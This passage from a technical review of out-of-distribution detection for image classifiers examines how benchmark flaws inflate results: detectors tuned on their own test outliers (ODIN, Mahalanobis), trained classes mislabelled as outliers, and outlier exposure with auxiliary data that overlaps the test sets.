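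Later results show that the correlation does not hold for every comparison. Zhang and colleagues expected two vision transformers, with ImageNet-1K accuracies of 81.1% and 81.6%, to detect outliers better than a ResNet-50 with 76.2%, but found no clear advantage. They suspect that most post-hoc detectors suit convolutional networks, because ASH and ReAct performed much worse on the transformers, while relative Mahalanobis performed better.

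The choice of score also matters within one architecture. Zhang and colleagues report results for seven ResNet-50 networks that differ in how the training images were altered. The correlation between accuracy and near-OOD AUROC in their figures is 0.87 for MSP and 0.64 for ASH. Two of these networks have accuracies of 77.6% and 77.4%, but ASH's near-OOD AUROC is 82.2% with one and 78.9% with the other.

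Fort and colleagues' results are the clearest counterexamples. All four networks in this table were pretrained on other images before training on CIFAR-100, and the outliers are from CIFAR-10. BiT is a large ResNet, and the ViT networks share one transformer architecture.

| Network | Accuracy | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT | 91.6% | 83.7% | 90.1% |
| ViT | 91.0% | 91.9% | 95.5% |
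| ViT, stopped early | 88.7% | 88.8% | 93.1% |
| ViT, pretrained without labels | 89.0% | 81.3% | 88.8% |

The early-stopped ViT is almost three points less accurate than BiT but does better with both scores. The models in the last two rows have the same architecture and nearly the same accuracy, yet their MSP AUROCs differ by 7.5 points. Pretraining makes such comparisons hard to interpret, because the pretraining data may have included the "unknown" classes. Vaze and colleagues give this as a possible reason their own ViT did not follow the trend.

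### Trained classes labelled as outliers

Holding out a class properly means training a new classifier without it. Labelling one of an existing classifier's classes "OOD" skips this step, so the classifier has already been trained on the supposed outliers. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026), a July preprint by an independent researcher, shows the problems this can cause.

The classifier sorted scanned documents into types, and the test treated memos as outliers although the classifier had trained on them. The detector had also used memos, among other documents, to model normal data. It therefore rated new memos as more normal than other familiar documents, and its AUROC was 0.326. Anyone who took this for a genuine near-OOD result would have concluded that the detector fails badly on similar classes. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the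 classifier, the AUROC was 0.911.

Balachandran checked the correction with 35 retrained models, 20 for documents and 15 for newsgroup posts, but none for natural images. In tests on CIFAR images, Balachandran deliberately introduced the error and left the classifiers unchanged. The better of two detectors had an AUROC of 25% to 78% when the detector's reference data included the supposed outlier class, and 81% to 100% when that class was removed. The higher values don't measure the detection of new classes, because the classifier had still learned to recognise the class.

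The preprint also proposes a warning sign that requires no retraining. The sign appears when a linear classifier given the labels separates the supposed outliers almost perfectly, while detectors without the labels score below 65%. In 24 standard pairings of image datasets and classifiers, it appeared once, for a CIFAR-100 classifier with CIFAR-10 as the outliers. This was a false alarm, since nobody had mislabelled a trained class and the pair is just hard. Balachandran therefore considers it more reliable to remove the suspect class from the detector's reference data and see whether the AUROC rises sharply.

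## Tuning a detector on the outliers it is tested on

A detector can also benefit from advance information about its test outliers if its settings are tuned on other images from the same dataset. ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector have settings, which MSP does not, and both were tuned separately for each outlier dataset in the papers that introduced them.

### ODIN

Liang, Li and Srikant introduced ODIN, a post-hoc detector with three steps, in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*.

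1. Divide the logits by a temperature $T$ before applying the softmax:

$$p_k(x; T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

2. Move every pixel value up or down by a small amount $\varepsilon$, in whichever direction raises the probability of the predicted class $\hat{y}$:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log p_{\hat{y}}(x; T)\big)$$

3. Run the altered image through the classifier and use its top probability, with the sign reversed, as the detector score:

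$$S_{\text{ODIN}}(x) = -\max_k p_k(\tilde{x}; T)$$

Changing the temperature can change the order of the images. For example, if one image has logits of 5, 4 and −3 and another has logits of 5, 3 and 3, their top probabilities at $T = 1$ are 73% and 79%, so the second looks more normal. At $T = 1{,}000$ they are 33.43% and 33.38%, so the first looks more normal. At high temperatures the order depends almost entirely on the average gap between the top logit and the others, which is 4.5 for the first image and 2 for the second. Liang and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 dog with logits like those of the first image, where the "dog" logit is close to the "cat" logit but far above the "truck" logit.

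The second step works because the same change of pixels affects images differently. For a small $\varepsilon$,

$$\log p_{\hat{y}}(\tilde{x}; T) \approx \log p_{\hat{y}}(x; T) + \varepsilon\,\lVert \nabla_x \log p_{\hat{y}}(x; T) \rVert_1$$

ID images tend to have larger gradients than outliers, so their top probability rises more.

To choose $T$ and $\varepsilon$, Liang and colleagues tried ten temperatures from 1 to 1,000 and 21 values of $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 0.004. For each outlier dataset, they set aside 1,000 random images, picked the settings with the lowest FPR95 on those, and tested on the rest. They didn't tune on any test images, but the tuning and test outliers came from the same dataset.

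The chosen settings varied with the outlier dataset. For a DenseNet (a type of convolutional network) trained on CIFAR-100, $\varepsilon$ was 0.0018 for shrunken LSUN photographs and 0.0038 for cropped ones, and $T$ was 1,000 for photographs but 1 for noise. Each row of ODIN's results therefore comes from a slightly different detector. An operator could not switch between these detectors, because incoming images aren't labeled by dataset.

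Liang and colleagues checked how much this matters by tuning ODIN on one outlier set and testing it on another, using CIFAR-10 classifiers. With the DenseNet, FPR95 on cropped LSUN images was 8.1% when they tuned on that set and 13.8% when they tuned on any of the other six. Tuning on cropped LSUN images roughly doubled FPR95 on the shrunken sets, for example from 4.8% to 10.4% on shrunken LSUN. MSP's FPR95 was 39.3% on cropped LSUN and 33.6% on shrunken LSUN, so ODIN kept most of its lead, and they concluded that the choice of tuning outliers seemed unimportant.

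That conclusion is too broad for the evidence. The seven sets covered fewer than seven kinds of outlier, since two consisted of noise and two came from the faulty resizing operation. The check also left out CIFAR-100 classifiers, for which the best settings differed more.

### The Mahalanobis detector

In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) described a four-step detector that measures how far an image's features are from those of the training images in the nearest class.

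1. Compute the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class, and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how features vary around the class means. All classes share this matrix.
2. Measure the distance from the image's features $h(x)$ to the closest class mean:

$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_c\,(h(x) - \mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h(x) - \mu_c)$$

3. Alter each pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that reduces this distance, then measure it again.
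4. Do the same at several layers of the network and add up the results with a weight $\alpha_\ell$ for each layer:

$$S(x) = \sum_{\ell} \alpha_\ell\, S_\ell(x)$$

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ scales each deviation relative to the normal variation in that direction. If features vary independently with a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, a deviation of 5 in the first direction adds 0.25 to the squared distance, while the same deviation in the second adds 25.

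The class means and the covariance matrix come from the training images alone, but $\varepsilon$ and the layer weights are tuned. Lee and colleagues tried 11 values of $\varepsilon$ and set the weights with logistic regression, a linear classifier that they trained to separate ID images from outliers. They did both with a separate validation set of 1,000 images from each pair of ID and OOD datasets, so this detector, too, was tuned on labelled examples from the dataset on which they then tested it.

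Their results for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the outliers, show how much the tunable parts contribute:

| Detector | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 89.88% | 67.53% |
| ODIN | 96.65% | 13.45% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer only | 93.92% | 45.49% |
| with altered pixels | 98.30% | 7.74% |
| with several layers | 98.37% | 8.55% |
| with both | 99.14% | 3.58% |

The plain Mahalanobis distance beats MSP but is well behind ODIN. The Mahalanobis detector overtakes ODIN only when it includes the components that Lee and colleagues tuned on SVHN images.

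#### Tuning on adversarial images

Lee and colleagues acknowledged that real outliers may not be available for tuning, so they repeated the experiment with adversarial images instead. They made these by shifting each pixel of an ID image slightly in the direction that increases the classifier's loss. The table gives the ResNet's AUROC, first with tuning on the test's outlier dataset and then on adversarial images.

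| Known classes | Outliers | MSP | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 89.9% | 96.7 → 86.5% | 99.1 → 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 91.0% | 94.0 → 93.9% | 99.5 → 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 91.0% | 94.1 → 93.7% | 99.7 → 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 79.5% | 93.9 → 72.0% | 98.4 → 84.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 77.2% | 87.6 → 83.6% | 98.2 → 87.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 75.8% | 85.6 → 81.9% | 98.2 → 82.3% |

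The paper's claim that tuning without outliers maintains the detector's performance is roughly true for CIFAR-10, but with CIFAR-100 the Mahalanobis detector lost 10 to 16 points of AUROC, and its FPR95 on SVHN rose from 8.1% to 58.1%. The paper also claims that the Mahalanobis detector tuned on adversarial images outperforms ODIN tuned on real outliers, but in three of these six rows it does not.

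When ODIN was tuned without SVHN images, it did worse than MSP on SVHN with both classifiers. The Mahalanobis detector still outperformed MSP in every comparison. Its near-perfect results on Tiny ImageNet and LSUN warrant some caution because Lee and colleagues used the downsized images from the ODIN paper. They observed that the early layers often detected these two sets better than the last layer did, as one would expect if the detector was relying on noise from the resizing.

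### OD-test

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, proposed OD-test, which uses three datasets instead of two. A detector learns from a source dataset and one outlier set, and the tester then measures it on outliers from a third dataset.

1. Train on the source's training images. This produces a family of possible detectors. For MSP, the family is the trained classifier with every possible threshold.
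2. Take one outlier set for tuning, and pick the member of the family that best separates it from the source's validation images.
3. Take a different outlier set and measure how accurately the chosen detector separates it from the source's test images.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every combination of tuning set and test set, and average the accuracies.

Source and outlier images count equally, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Shafaei and colleagues used six source datasets, ranging from MNIST to 96-by-96-pixel photographs, and their outlier sets included two kinds of noise. The datasets formed 46 compatible pairs of one source set and one outlier set. Each pair left six or seven other outlier sets to test on, making 308 triplets in total.

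The clearest result comes from a network trained directly to tell the source dataset from the tuning outliers. Its accuracy was almost perfect over the 46 pairs but averaged 68% over the 308 triplets, because learning to separate two particular datasets helped little with a third.

Other methods lost accuracy too, and in general those with more freedom to fit the tuning outliers lost more. ODIN was the best method on the larger and more varied images, but Shafaei and colleagues put the accuracy of all methods there between 60% and 78%. Comparing raw pixels with those of the nearest training image did better on average than a threshold on the top softmax probability, in both the pairs and the triplets.

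These accuracies are not directly comparable with AUROC, because OD-test also reuses the threshold chosen on the tuning outliers. If those outliers are noise images with very low top probabilities, a threshold that separates them perfectly from the source images may be so low that it accepts most photographs of unfamiliar objects, even if the photographs mostly score below the source images. Shafaei and colleagues require each method to pick its own threshold because this makes the results simpler to combine and compare. But part of the fall in accuracy from pairs to triplets may then come from badly placed thresholds rather than worse scores.

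### Choosing settings without the test outliers

One remedy is to tune the detector without outliers. *Generalized ODIN* (2020), by Hsu and colleagues, replaces ODIN's fixed temperature with one that the network learns to compute. It also searches for $\varepsilon$ without OOD data. ODIN's original search used an equal mix of ID images and outliers and was run separately for each outlier dataset, so a benchmark with seven outlier sets produced seven values of $\varepsilon$. The new search keeps ODIN's idea that altering the pixels raises the scores of ID images more than those of outliers.

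By this description, *Generalized ODIN* did not choose $\varepsilon$ on test outliers. But the rule covers only $\varepsilon$, and researchers make many other choices while developing a method, such as the design of the last layer, often after seeing benchmark results.

OpenOOD v1.5 instead supplies validation outliers for choosing settings. With settings chosen this way, ODIN's AUROC on the near sets for CIFAR-10 is 82.87%, compared with 88.03% for MSP. In a similar test in ODIN's own paper, with CIFAR-100 images as outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier, ODIN raised the AUROC from 89.0% to 89.8%. The classifiers and outlier sets differ between the two papers, so tuning may not explain the whole reversal. The reversal does resemble the adversarial experiment, where ODIN fell below MSP on some sets.

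OpenOOD takes its validation outliers from datasets that also supply some of its test outliers, namely Tiny ImageNet for CIFAR-100 and OpenImage-O for ImageNet-1K. The images differ, but the validation outliers are not fully independent of the test, because a setting that happens to suit Tiny ImageNet photographs will still help on one of the six CIFAR-100 test sets.

Another option is to treat some of the known classes as outliers, retrain the classifier without them, and choose the detector's settings using those classes. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, tried this on CIFAR-100 for a detector with one tunable constant. The best constant varied by a factor of about ten depending on which classes they left out, and the tuned detector did worse than a score with no settings to tune.

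### How much of the gain is specific to one dataset

The main purpose of Lee and Kang's paper, a preprint from October 2026, is to measure how much of a tuned detector's result depends on having seen the test's outlier dataset. They split the ID images into two halves, $A$ and $B$, and did the same with every outlier dataset. Then they fitted each detector in two ways:

- Same dataset: fit on $A$ and the first half of outlier dataset $t$.
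- Held out: fit on $A$ and the first halves of all the other outlier datasets.

Both versions face the same test, $B$ against the second half of $t$. The inflation is the average difference in AUROC over the set $\mathcal{T}$ of outlier datasets:

$$I = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|} \sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \big[\text{AUROC}_{\text{same}}(t) - \text{AUROC}_{\text{held out}}(t)\big]$$

They used 11 public ImageNet-1K classifiers with five outlier sets, and six network designs for CIFAR-100, each trained three times, with six outlier sets.

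To see what fitting adds, they needed a good score without any settings. Let $d_c$ be the squared Mahalanobis distance from the image to class $c$. Their score, VarRatio, is

$$S(x) = \log \min_c d_c - \log \text{Var}_c(d_c)$$

The score is high when an image is far from its nearest class and about equally far from all the others. It outperformed a recent version of the Mahalanobis detector on 16 of the 17 networks, so it is a strong baseline.

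The table shows the AUROC for increasingly flexible fits. The 13 summary scores include the distance to the nearest class, the energy and the gap between the top two logits.

| What they fitted | ImageNet-1K, same dataset | ImageNet-1K, held out | CIFAR-100, same dataset | CIFAR-100, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VarRatio) | 89.13% | 89.13% | 80.84% | 80.84% |
| One constant | 89.91% | 89.39% | 82.28% | 80.75% |
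| Linear, 13 summary scores | 92.09% | 90.15% | 85.23% | 80.42% |
| Small network, 13 summary scores | 93.37% | 89.84% | 87.62% | 79.77% |
| Linear, all features | 98.91% | 91.65% | 94.51% | 74.70% |
| Small network, all features | 99.08% | 91.41% | 94.21% | 74.54% |

On ImageNet-1K, the linear fit on all features beats VarRatio by almost ten points when tested on the outliers it was tuned on, but by only 2.5 points on a new outlier dataset. On CIFAR-100, its lead of almost 14 points becomes a deficit of six. The difference between the two tests is even larger at a fixed threshold, where the fit's FPR95 rises from 5.0% to 35.3% on ImageNet-1K and from 26.2% to 79.8% on CIFAR-100.

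Lee and Kang also tested the practice that OpenOOD prescribes, choosing one constant on the designated validation dataset and using it for every test set. The inflation was effectively zero, at −0.02 points on ImageNet-1K and 0.01 on CIFAR-100. One reason is that the constant gained little over VarRatio, scoring 89.40% against 89.13% on ImageNet-1K and 80.74% against 80.84% on CIFAR-100. Their result supports using validation outliers to choose a single constant, but not to tune anything more flexible.

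#### Why the gain disappears

Ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples, can't explain the inflation, because even the same-dataset test uses new images. The number of fitted parameters also explains little. On ImageNet-1K, the small network on 13 summary scores has about 140,000 parameters and an inflation of 3.5 points, while the linear fit on all features has only about a thousand parameters and an inflation of 7.3 points.

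The more important factor is whether the fit can use information about which known classes an image resembles. Suppose the tuning outliers are photographs of plants, and many lie close to the classifier's "daisy" class. A flexible fit can learn to flag images near "daisy", which works on other photographs from that dataset but not on images of textures.

Lee and Kang tested this by giving the same linear method an image's distances to all the classes, either in their usual order or sorted by size. Both lists contain the same numbers, but sorting hides which distance belongs to which class. On ImageNet-1K, the inflation was 8.3 points for the unsorted list and 3.1 for the sorted one. On CIFAR-100, it was 16.8 points for the unsorted list and 6.8 for the sorted one. The inflation was larger for the unsorted list on all 17 networks.

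Geometry explains the rest. Let $\Delta_t$ be the vector from the mean of the ID images to the mean of outlier dataset $t$, with distances measured relative to normal variation as in the Mahalanobis distance. A linear detector fitted to $t$ looks along this vector, so it separates the two means by the full length $\lVert \Delta_t \rVert$. A detector fitted to the other outlier datasets looks along their average vector instead. If the angle between the two directions is $\theta_t$, it separates the means by only $\lVert \Delta_t \rVert \cos\theta_t$. The loss is therefore

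$$\lVert \Delta_t \rVert\,(1 - \cos\theta_t)$$

This separation is the $d$ in the bell-curve formula for AUROC, $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$. For example, if the length is 3 and the angle is 60 degrees, the separation falls from 3 to 1.5, and the AUROC falls from 98% to 86%.

Outlier datasets lie in similar directions from the ID images when the detector's input shows only how far away the classes are (average cosine 0.91), and in quite different directions when it shows which classes are close (0.42). Across 274 combinations of input and ImageNet-1K classifier, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the measured loss. The formula assumes a linear detector and equal variation in ID images and outliers, so it describes the small networks only by analogy.

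#### What the measurement leaves open

The held-out results depend on how many outlier datasets the benchmark offers. The inflation fell as Lee and Kang added datasets to the fit, and it was still falling when they had no more to add. A detector fitted on 50 varied datasets might keep much more of its gain on held-out datasets than one fitted on four or five. Researchers who train a classifier on a large collection of outliers hope for a similar effect.

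The experiment did not include ODIN or the Mahalanobis detector with several layers. Both have few settings, like the linear fits with two to four inputs, whose scores were inflated by only 0.7 to 1.2 points on ImageNet-1K and 1.7 to 2.5 on CIFAR-100. The Mahalanobis detector lost much more on CIFAR-100 when Lee, Lee and colleagues switched to tuning on adversarial images, perhaps because those are a poorer substitute for outliers than another collection of photographs. Rerunning both detectors with the outlier dataset held out from tuning would show how much of their published lead over MSP came from the tuning.

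## Training with auxiliary outliers

Training on auxiliary outliers changes the classifier itself, whereas tuning on outliers changes only a detector's settings. The best-known method of this kind is outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced in 2018. They wanted a network trained on a large and varied collection of outliers to learn to recognise unfamiliar images of any kind, including kinds it had never seen. A test can show that the network has learned this only if the test outliers differ enough from the auxiliary ones.

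### The extra loss term

Ordinary training minimises the average of $-\log p_y(x)$, where $p_y(x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class $y$ of image $x$. Outlier exposure adds a second average over auxiliary images $x'$, which have no correct class:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\Big]$$

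The second bracket is smallest when the classifier gives all $K$ classes the same probability. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much this matters compared with labelling the known classes correctly.

Take a classifier with ten classes. If it gives an auxiliary image 99% for one class and splits the remaining 1% evenly among the other nine, the extra term is

$$-\tfrac{1}{10}\,(\log 0.99 + 9 \log 0.00111) = 6.12$$

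For a uniform prediction it is $-\log 0.1 = 2.30$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the two predictions add 3.06 and 1.15 to the loss.

The derivative of the extra term with respect to the logit $z_k$ is $p_k - 1/K$. For the confident prediction, the derivative is 0.89 for the top class and about −0.10 for each of the others, so a training step lowers the top logit and raises the rest. For the uniform prediction, it is zero for every class, so the image has no further effect.

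The extra term also penalises predictions that already have a low MSP. If the classifier splits 99% of the probability evenly between two classes and 1% evenly among the other eight, the top probability is only 49.5%, but the extra term is still 5.49. Training therefore also raises the tiny probabilities, which MSP does not use. Hendrycks and colleagues got better results when they used the extra term, with its sign reversed, as the detector score. For a Tiny ImageNet classifier, this lowered the average FPR95 from 14.0% to 7.5% and raised the AUROC on Gaussian noise from 76.5% to 97.1%, without changing the network.

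They set $\lambda$ to 0.5 for all image classifiers, after trials on noise and distorted ID images instead of the test outliers. In most experiments they first trained an ordinary classifier and then fine-tuned a copy with the extra term for ten passes through the ID training data. The alternative is to include the outliers from the start. For CIFAR-10 they compared both:

| Training | Classification error | FPR95 |
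|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.16% | 34.94% |
| Fine-tuned with outliers | 5.27% | 9.50% |
| With outliers from the start | 4.26% | 6.15% |

As elsewhere in the paper, FPR95 here counts false alarms on ID images. Training with outliers from the start gave a better classifier and detector than fine-tuning, but it takes more time and sometimes more memory, so the paper uses fine-tuning elsewhere. The paper also gives 9.50% and 6.15% as the calibration errors of the same two networks, which looks like a copying mistake. The 9.50% agrees with the main results, so the 6.15% is less certain.

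Hendrycks and colleagues also tried adding a "none of these" class for outliers and found that it detected them less well than uniform targets on the known classes.

### The 2018 experiments

For SVHN and CIFAR classifiers, the auxiliary images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of web pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. Those pictures are too small for Tiny ImageNet and Places365 classifiers, which trained on ImageNet-22K, the full ImageNet collection of about 22,000 classes. Each classifier faced eight or nine sets of test outliers, including noise, computer-generated blobs, textures, digits and scenes. These are the averages, before and after fine-tuning:

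| Known classes | Auxiliary images | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Tiny Images | 98.0 → 100.0% | 6.3 → 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny Images | 89.3 → 97.8% | 34.9 → 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny Images | 73.1 → 87.9% | 62.7 → 38.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet-22K | 64.9 → 92.2% | 66.3 → 14.0% |
| Places365 | ImageNet-22K | 66.5 → 90.6% | 63.5 → 28.2% |

Artificial images account for part of the gain. For CIFAR-100, the average AUROC rose by 15 points across all eight test sets. The average rise was 22 points on the three artificial sets (two kinds of noise and the blobs) and 10 points on the other five.

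The gain from training with auxiliary outliers almost disappeared on two of the hardest test sets. With CIFAR-10 images as test outliers for the CIFAR-100 classifier, AUROC rose only from 75.4% to 75.7%. With photographs from 69 new scene classes as test outliers for the Places365 classifier, AUROC rose from 61.5% to 63.1%, and FPR95 stayed at about 87%.

The Tiny ImageNet classifier is a puzzling exception. Its test outliers included photographs from the 800 ImageNet-1K classes outside Tiny ImageNet, which should be hard to detect, but AUROC on them rose from 72.8% to 97.9%. Cropping may explain this. Tiny ImageNet's pictures are cropped around the labelled object, and Hendrycks and colleagues cropped the test outliers in the same way only "when possible". If most auxiliary images were not cropped this way, the classifier could learn to flag pictures in which the object does not fill the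 frame.

Outlier exposure also helps generative models detect OOD images. Hendrycks and colleagues took a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned it with a loss that applies until an outlier's negative log-likelihood exceeds an ID image's by at least one unit per pixel. AUROC rose from 15.8% to 75.8% on SVHN and from 52.4% to 68.5% on CIFAR-100. Both results are well below the 98.4% and 93.3% that the CIFAR-10 classifier reached with MSP after outlier exposure.

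### Which auxiliary images help

Hendrycks and colleagues found that the variety of the auxiliary data mattered more than the quantity. Fine-tuning used only about 1% of Tiny Images, and limiting it to 50,000 images made hardly any difference. A CIFAR-10 classifier had an average AUPR of 59.2% without outliers, 78.5% when exposed to ten classes from CIFAR-100, and 90.5% with Tiny Images. Average AUPR rose to 85.1% with 30 CIFAR-100 classes and 85.3% with 50, and adding more classes after that barely helped. The paper does not specify whether CIFAR-100 remained among the test outliers in this experiment. If it did, some of the gain came from testing on the auxiliary dataset.

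In the opposite direction, a CIFAR-100 classifier exposed to CIFAR-10 hardly improved, probably because ten classes of animals and vehicles cover too little beyond the 100 classes it was already trained on.

Noisy copies of the ID images also failed as auxiliary outliers, because the classifier quickly learned to recognise the noise and did not get better at detecting other outliers. Similarly, in the text experiments, the network could tell auxiliary text from known text by superficial cues, so processing the auxiliary text to look more like the known text improved detection considerably. Giving more weight to the most difficult auxiliary outliers during training improved detection on the hardest test sets but made it slightly worse on noise.

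### The withdrawal of 80 Million Tiny Images

In the summer of 2020, Bill Freeman and Antonio Torralba of MIT and Rob Fergus of New York University took their Tiny Images dataset offline, apologised, and asked researchers to stop using it and delete their copies. VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* reports that it contained nearly 2,000 images labelled with a racial slur, as well as other offensive labels and pornographic pictures taken without consent. The Next Web (2020) quotes their explanation that an automated procedure had collected the pictures using nouns from WordNet. They decided against cleaning the dataset because it was so large, and its pictures so small, that even manual inspection could not guarantee the removal of all offensive images.

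The withdrawal of Tiny Images left CIFAR experiments without their standard auxiliary set. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2019) offer a replacement, 300K Random Images, in *outlier exposure*, the code repository for their paper. It is a subset of Tiny Images from which they removed pictures of CIFAR, Places and LSUN classes and pictures with "divisive metadata". pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.tinyimages* includes it and describes it as often used for auxiliary data. Part of Tiny Images therefore remains in circulation, although its creators had asked people to delete all copies. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are also subsets of Tiny Images, with their own labels, and remain standard.

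Other researchers use ImageNet photographs instead, so "outlier exposure on CIFAR-10" can now refer to classifiers with quite different training data. Researchers comparing methods need to name the auxiliary set, since the 2018 ablation shows how much the choice can affect results.

The replacement also shows how limited the original precautions were. In 2018, Hendrycks and colleagues removed only the CIFAR images from Tiny Images and only the ImageNet-1K images from ImageNet-22K. This kept the same photograph from appearing in both training and testing, but the training and test outliers could still share classes. For example, Tiny Images could contain other photographs of oranges and leopards, which are CIFAR-100 classes used as test outliers.

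### Classes shared by auxiliary and test outliers

Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier trains on photographs of oranges as auxiliary outliers, and the test outliers are also oranges. The classifier has learned how to respond to oranges, much as it has learned how to respond to dogs, so the test measures ordinary recognition of new photographs from trained classes, not how the classifier would treat a kind of object missing from its training.

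Zhang and colleagues report this flaw in the first version of their own benchmark. In OpenOOD v1, the auxiliary and test outliers had classes in common, which, they write, "silently turned OOD detection into a trivial supervised classification problem". Version 1.5 requires the two to have no classes in common and provides two auxiliary sets:

- TIN-597, for CIFAR classifiers. Zhang and colleagues started from the 800 ImageNet-1K classes that are not in Tiny ImageNet, one of the test sets. They then used WordNet to remove 203 classes related to those of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.
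- ImageNet-800, for ImageNet-200, a benchmark in which the classifier knows only 200 of the ImageNet-1K classes. The other 800 classes serve as auxiliary outliers.

They provide no auxiliary set for ImageNet-1K, because images that do not overlap with the test outliers are hard to find and no method that trains on auxiliary outliers had succeeded on that dataset. *Natural Adversarial Examples Supplementary Materials* reports that the inventors of outlier exposure could not get it to work on ImageNet-1K at 224 by 224 pixels.

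Checking class names does not completely separate the auxiliary outliers from the test outliers. ImageNet-200 uses the same test outlier sets as ImageNet-1K, including SSB-hard, and Bitterwolf and colleagues found ImageNet-1K classes in 41.6% of the SSB-hard images they sampled. If those images are spread evenly over the 1,000 classes, four fifths of them show a class from ImageNet-800, the auxiliary set, so about a third of SSB-hard would show classes that the classifier had trained on as outliers.

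The rule also allows training and test outliers to come from the same source. TIN-597 and Tiny ImageNet have no classes in common, but both consist of ImageNet photographs, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels for a CIFAR classifier. A network can learn to flag such photographs regardless of what they show. The post-hoc detectors that Lee and Kang fitted to outliers relied largely on such differences between datasets, and a whole network has even more freedom to learn them.

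### Results with disjoint classes

Zhang and colleagues trained three ResNet-18 networks for each entry in this table and report the average. Both methods use the top softmax probability as the detector score.

| Known classes | Near AUROC, MSP | Near AUROC, outlier exposure | Far AUROC, MSP | Far AUROC, outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.03% | 94.82% | 90.73% | 96.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.27% | 88.30% | 77.76% | 81.41% |
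| ImageNet-200 | 83.34% | 84.84% | 90.13% | 89.02% |

Classification accuracy fell by about half a point in each case. Outlier exposure has the best near-OOD result on CIFAR-100, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the resemblance between TIN-597 and Tiny ImageNet. A rough calculation supports this explanation. The near group consists of CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, so if the AUROC on CIFAR-10 stayed at about 80%, MSP's average for the group, the AUROC on Tiny ImageNet must have been about 97%. A score that high on unseen object classes would be remarkable unless the network had learned to recognise shrunken ImageNet photographs.

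The far results on CIFAR are better evidence that outlier exposure can generalise, because the digits, textures and scenes come from different sources from TIN-597. Outlier exposure gains 5.3 points on the far sets for CIFAR-10 and 3.7 for CIFAR-100. Some methods do as well without outliers. LogitNorm, which trains the classifier on logit vectors scaled to the same length, reaches 96.74% on the far sets for CIFAR-10, and *Generalized ODIN* reaches 85.67% for CIFAR-100.

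On ImageNet-200, outlier exposure has a far-outlier AUROC 1.1 points lower than MSP's, a gap several times the variation between training runs. ASH reaches 93.90% on the same sets with the ordinarily trained classifier. Two other methods that train on outliers, MCD and UDG, do no better than outlier exposure, with far AUROCs of 88.94% and 82.09%. UDG also reduces classification accuracy from 86.4% to 68.1%.

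Zhang and colleagues conclude that training on outliers helps mainly when they resemble the test outliers. Li and colleagues reached a similar view after outlier exposure failed to help with MNIST digits, which look very different from photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues had argued that training and test outliers need not be similar, because an SVHN classifier trained with natural images as outliers learned to detect emojis. But this was an easy case, since the classifier already had an AUROC of 96.4% on those emojis without outlier training. A classifier trained only on house numbers can also treat almost any other picture as an outlier, whereas one with 200 varied classes must make finer distinctions.

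#### Does the advantage fade with scale?

Lee and Kang cite *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024; journal version 2025) for the finding that the advantage of outlier exposure decreases as benchmarks get larger. The OpenOOD results are consistent with this, as the gain on far outliers shrinks from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 and becomes a loss on ImageNet-200. But these results don't isolate the effect of scale, because ImageNet-200 also has larger images, different test outliers and a different auxiliary set.

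The choice of auxiliary set may strongly affect the results. For CIFAR classifiers, TIN-597 comes from a different collection than the known images, so a network can reduce the extra loss term partly by telling the collections apart. For ImageNet-200 classifiers, ImageNet-800 comes from the same collection as the known classes, which removes that shortcut. Some of the gain from outlier exposure on CIFAR may therefore come from recognising which collection an image belongs to. Training one ImageNet-200 classifier with ImageNet-800 and another with outliers from a different collection would help to separate the effect of the collection from that of scale.

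*Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes a similar same-source experiment, with 100 ImageNet-1K classes as the known classes and 800 others as auxiliary outliers. Outlier exposure had an average AUROC of 85.78% and an FPR95 of 69.17%. The paper's own method, RecOE, had a better FPR95 (63.57%) but a worse AUROC (80.78%). The comparison doesn't include an ordinarily trained classifier, so it doesn't show how much either method gained from the outliers.

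### Softer targets

The uniform target may also be a weakness. *AOE* argues that reducing the differences between class probabilities on outliers helps up to a point, but that reducing them further makes ID images and outliers harder to separate. It therefore replaces the uniform target with the classifier's own prediction, softened by a learned temperature.

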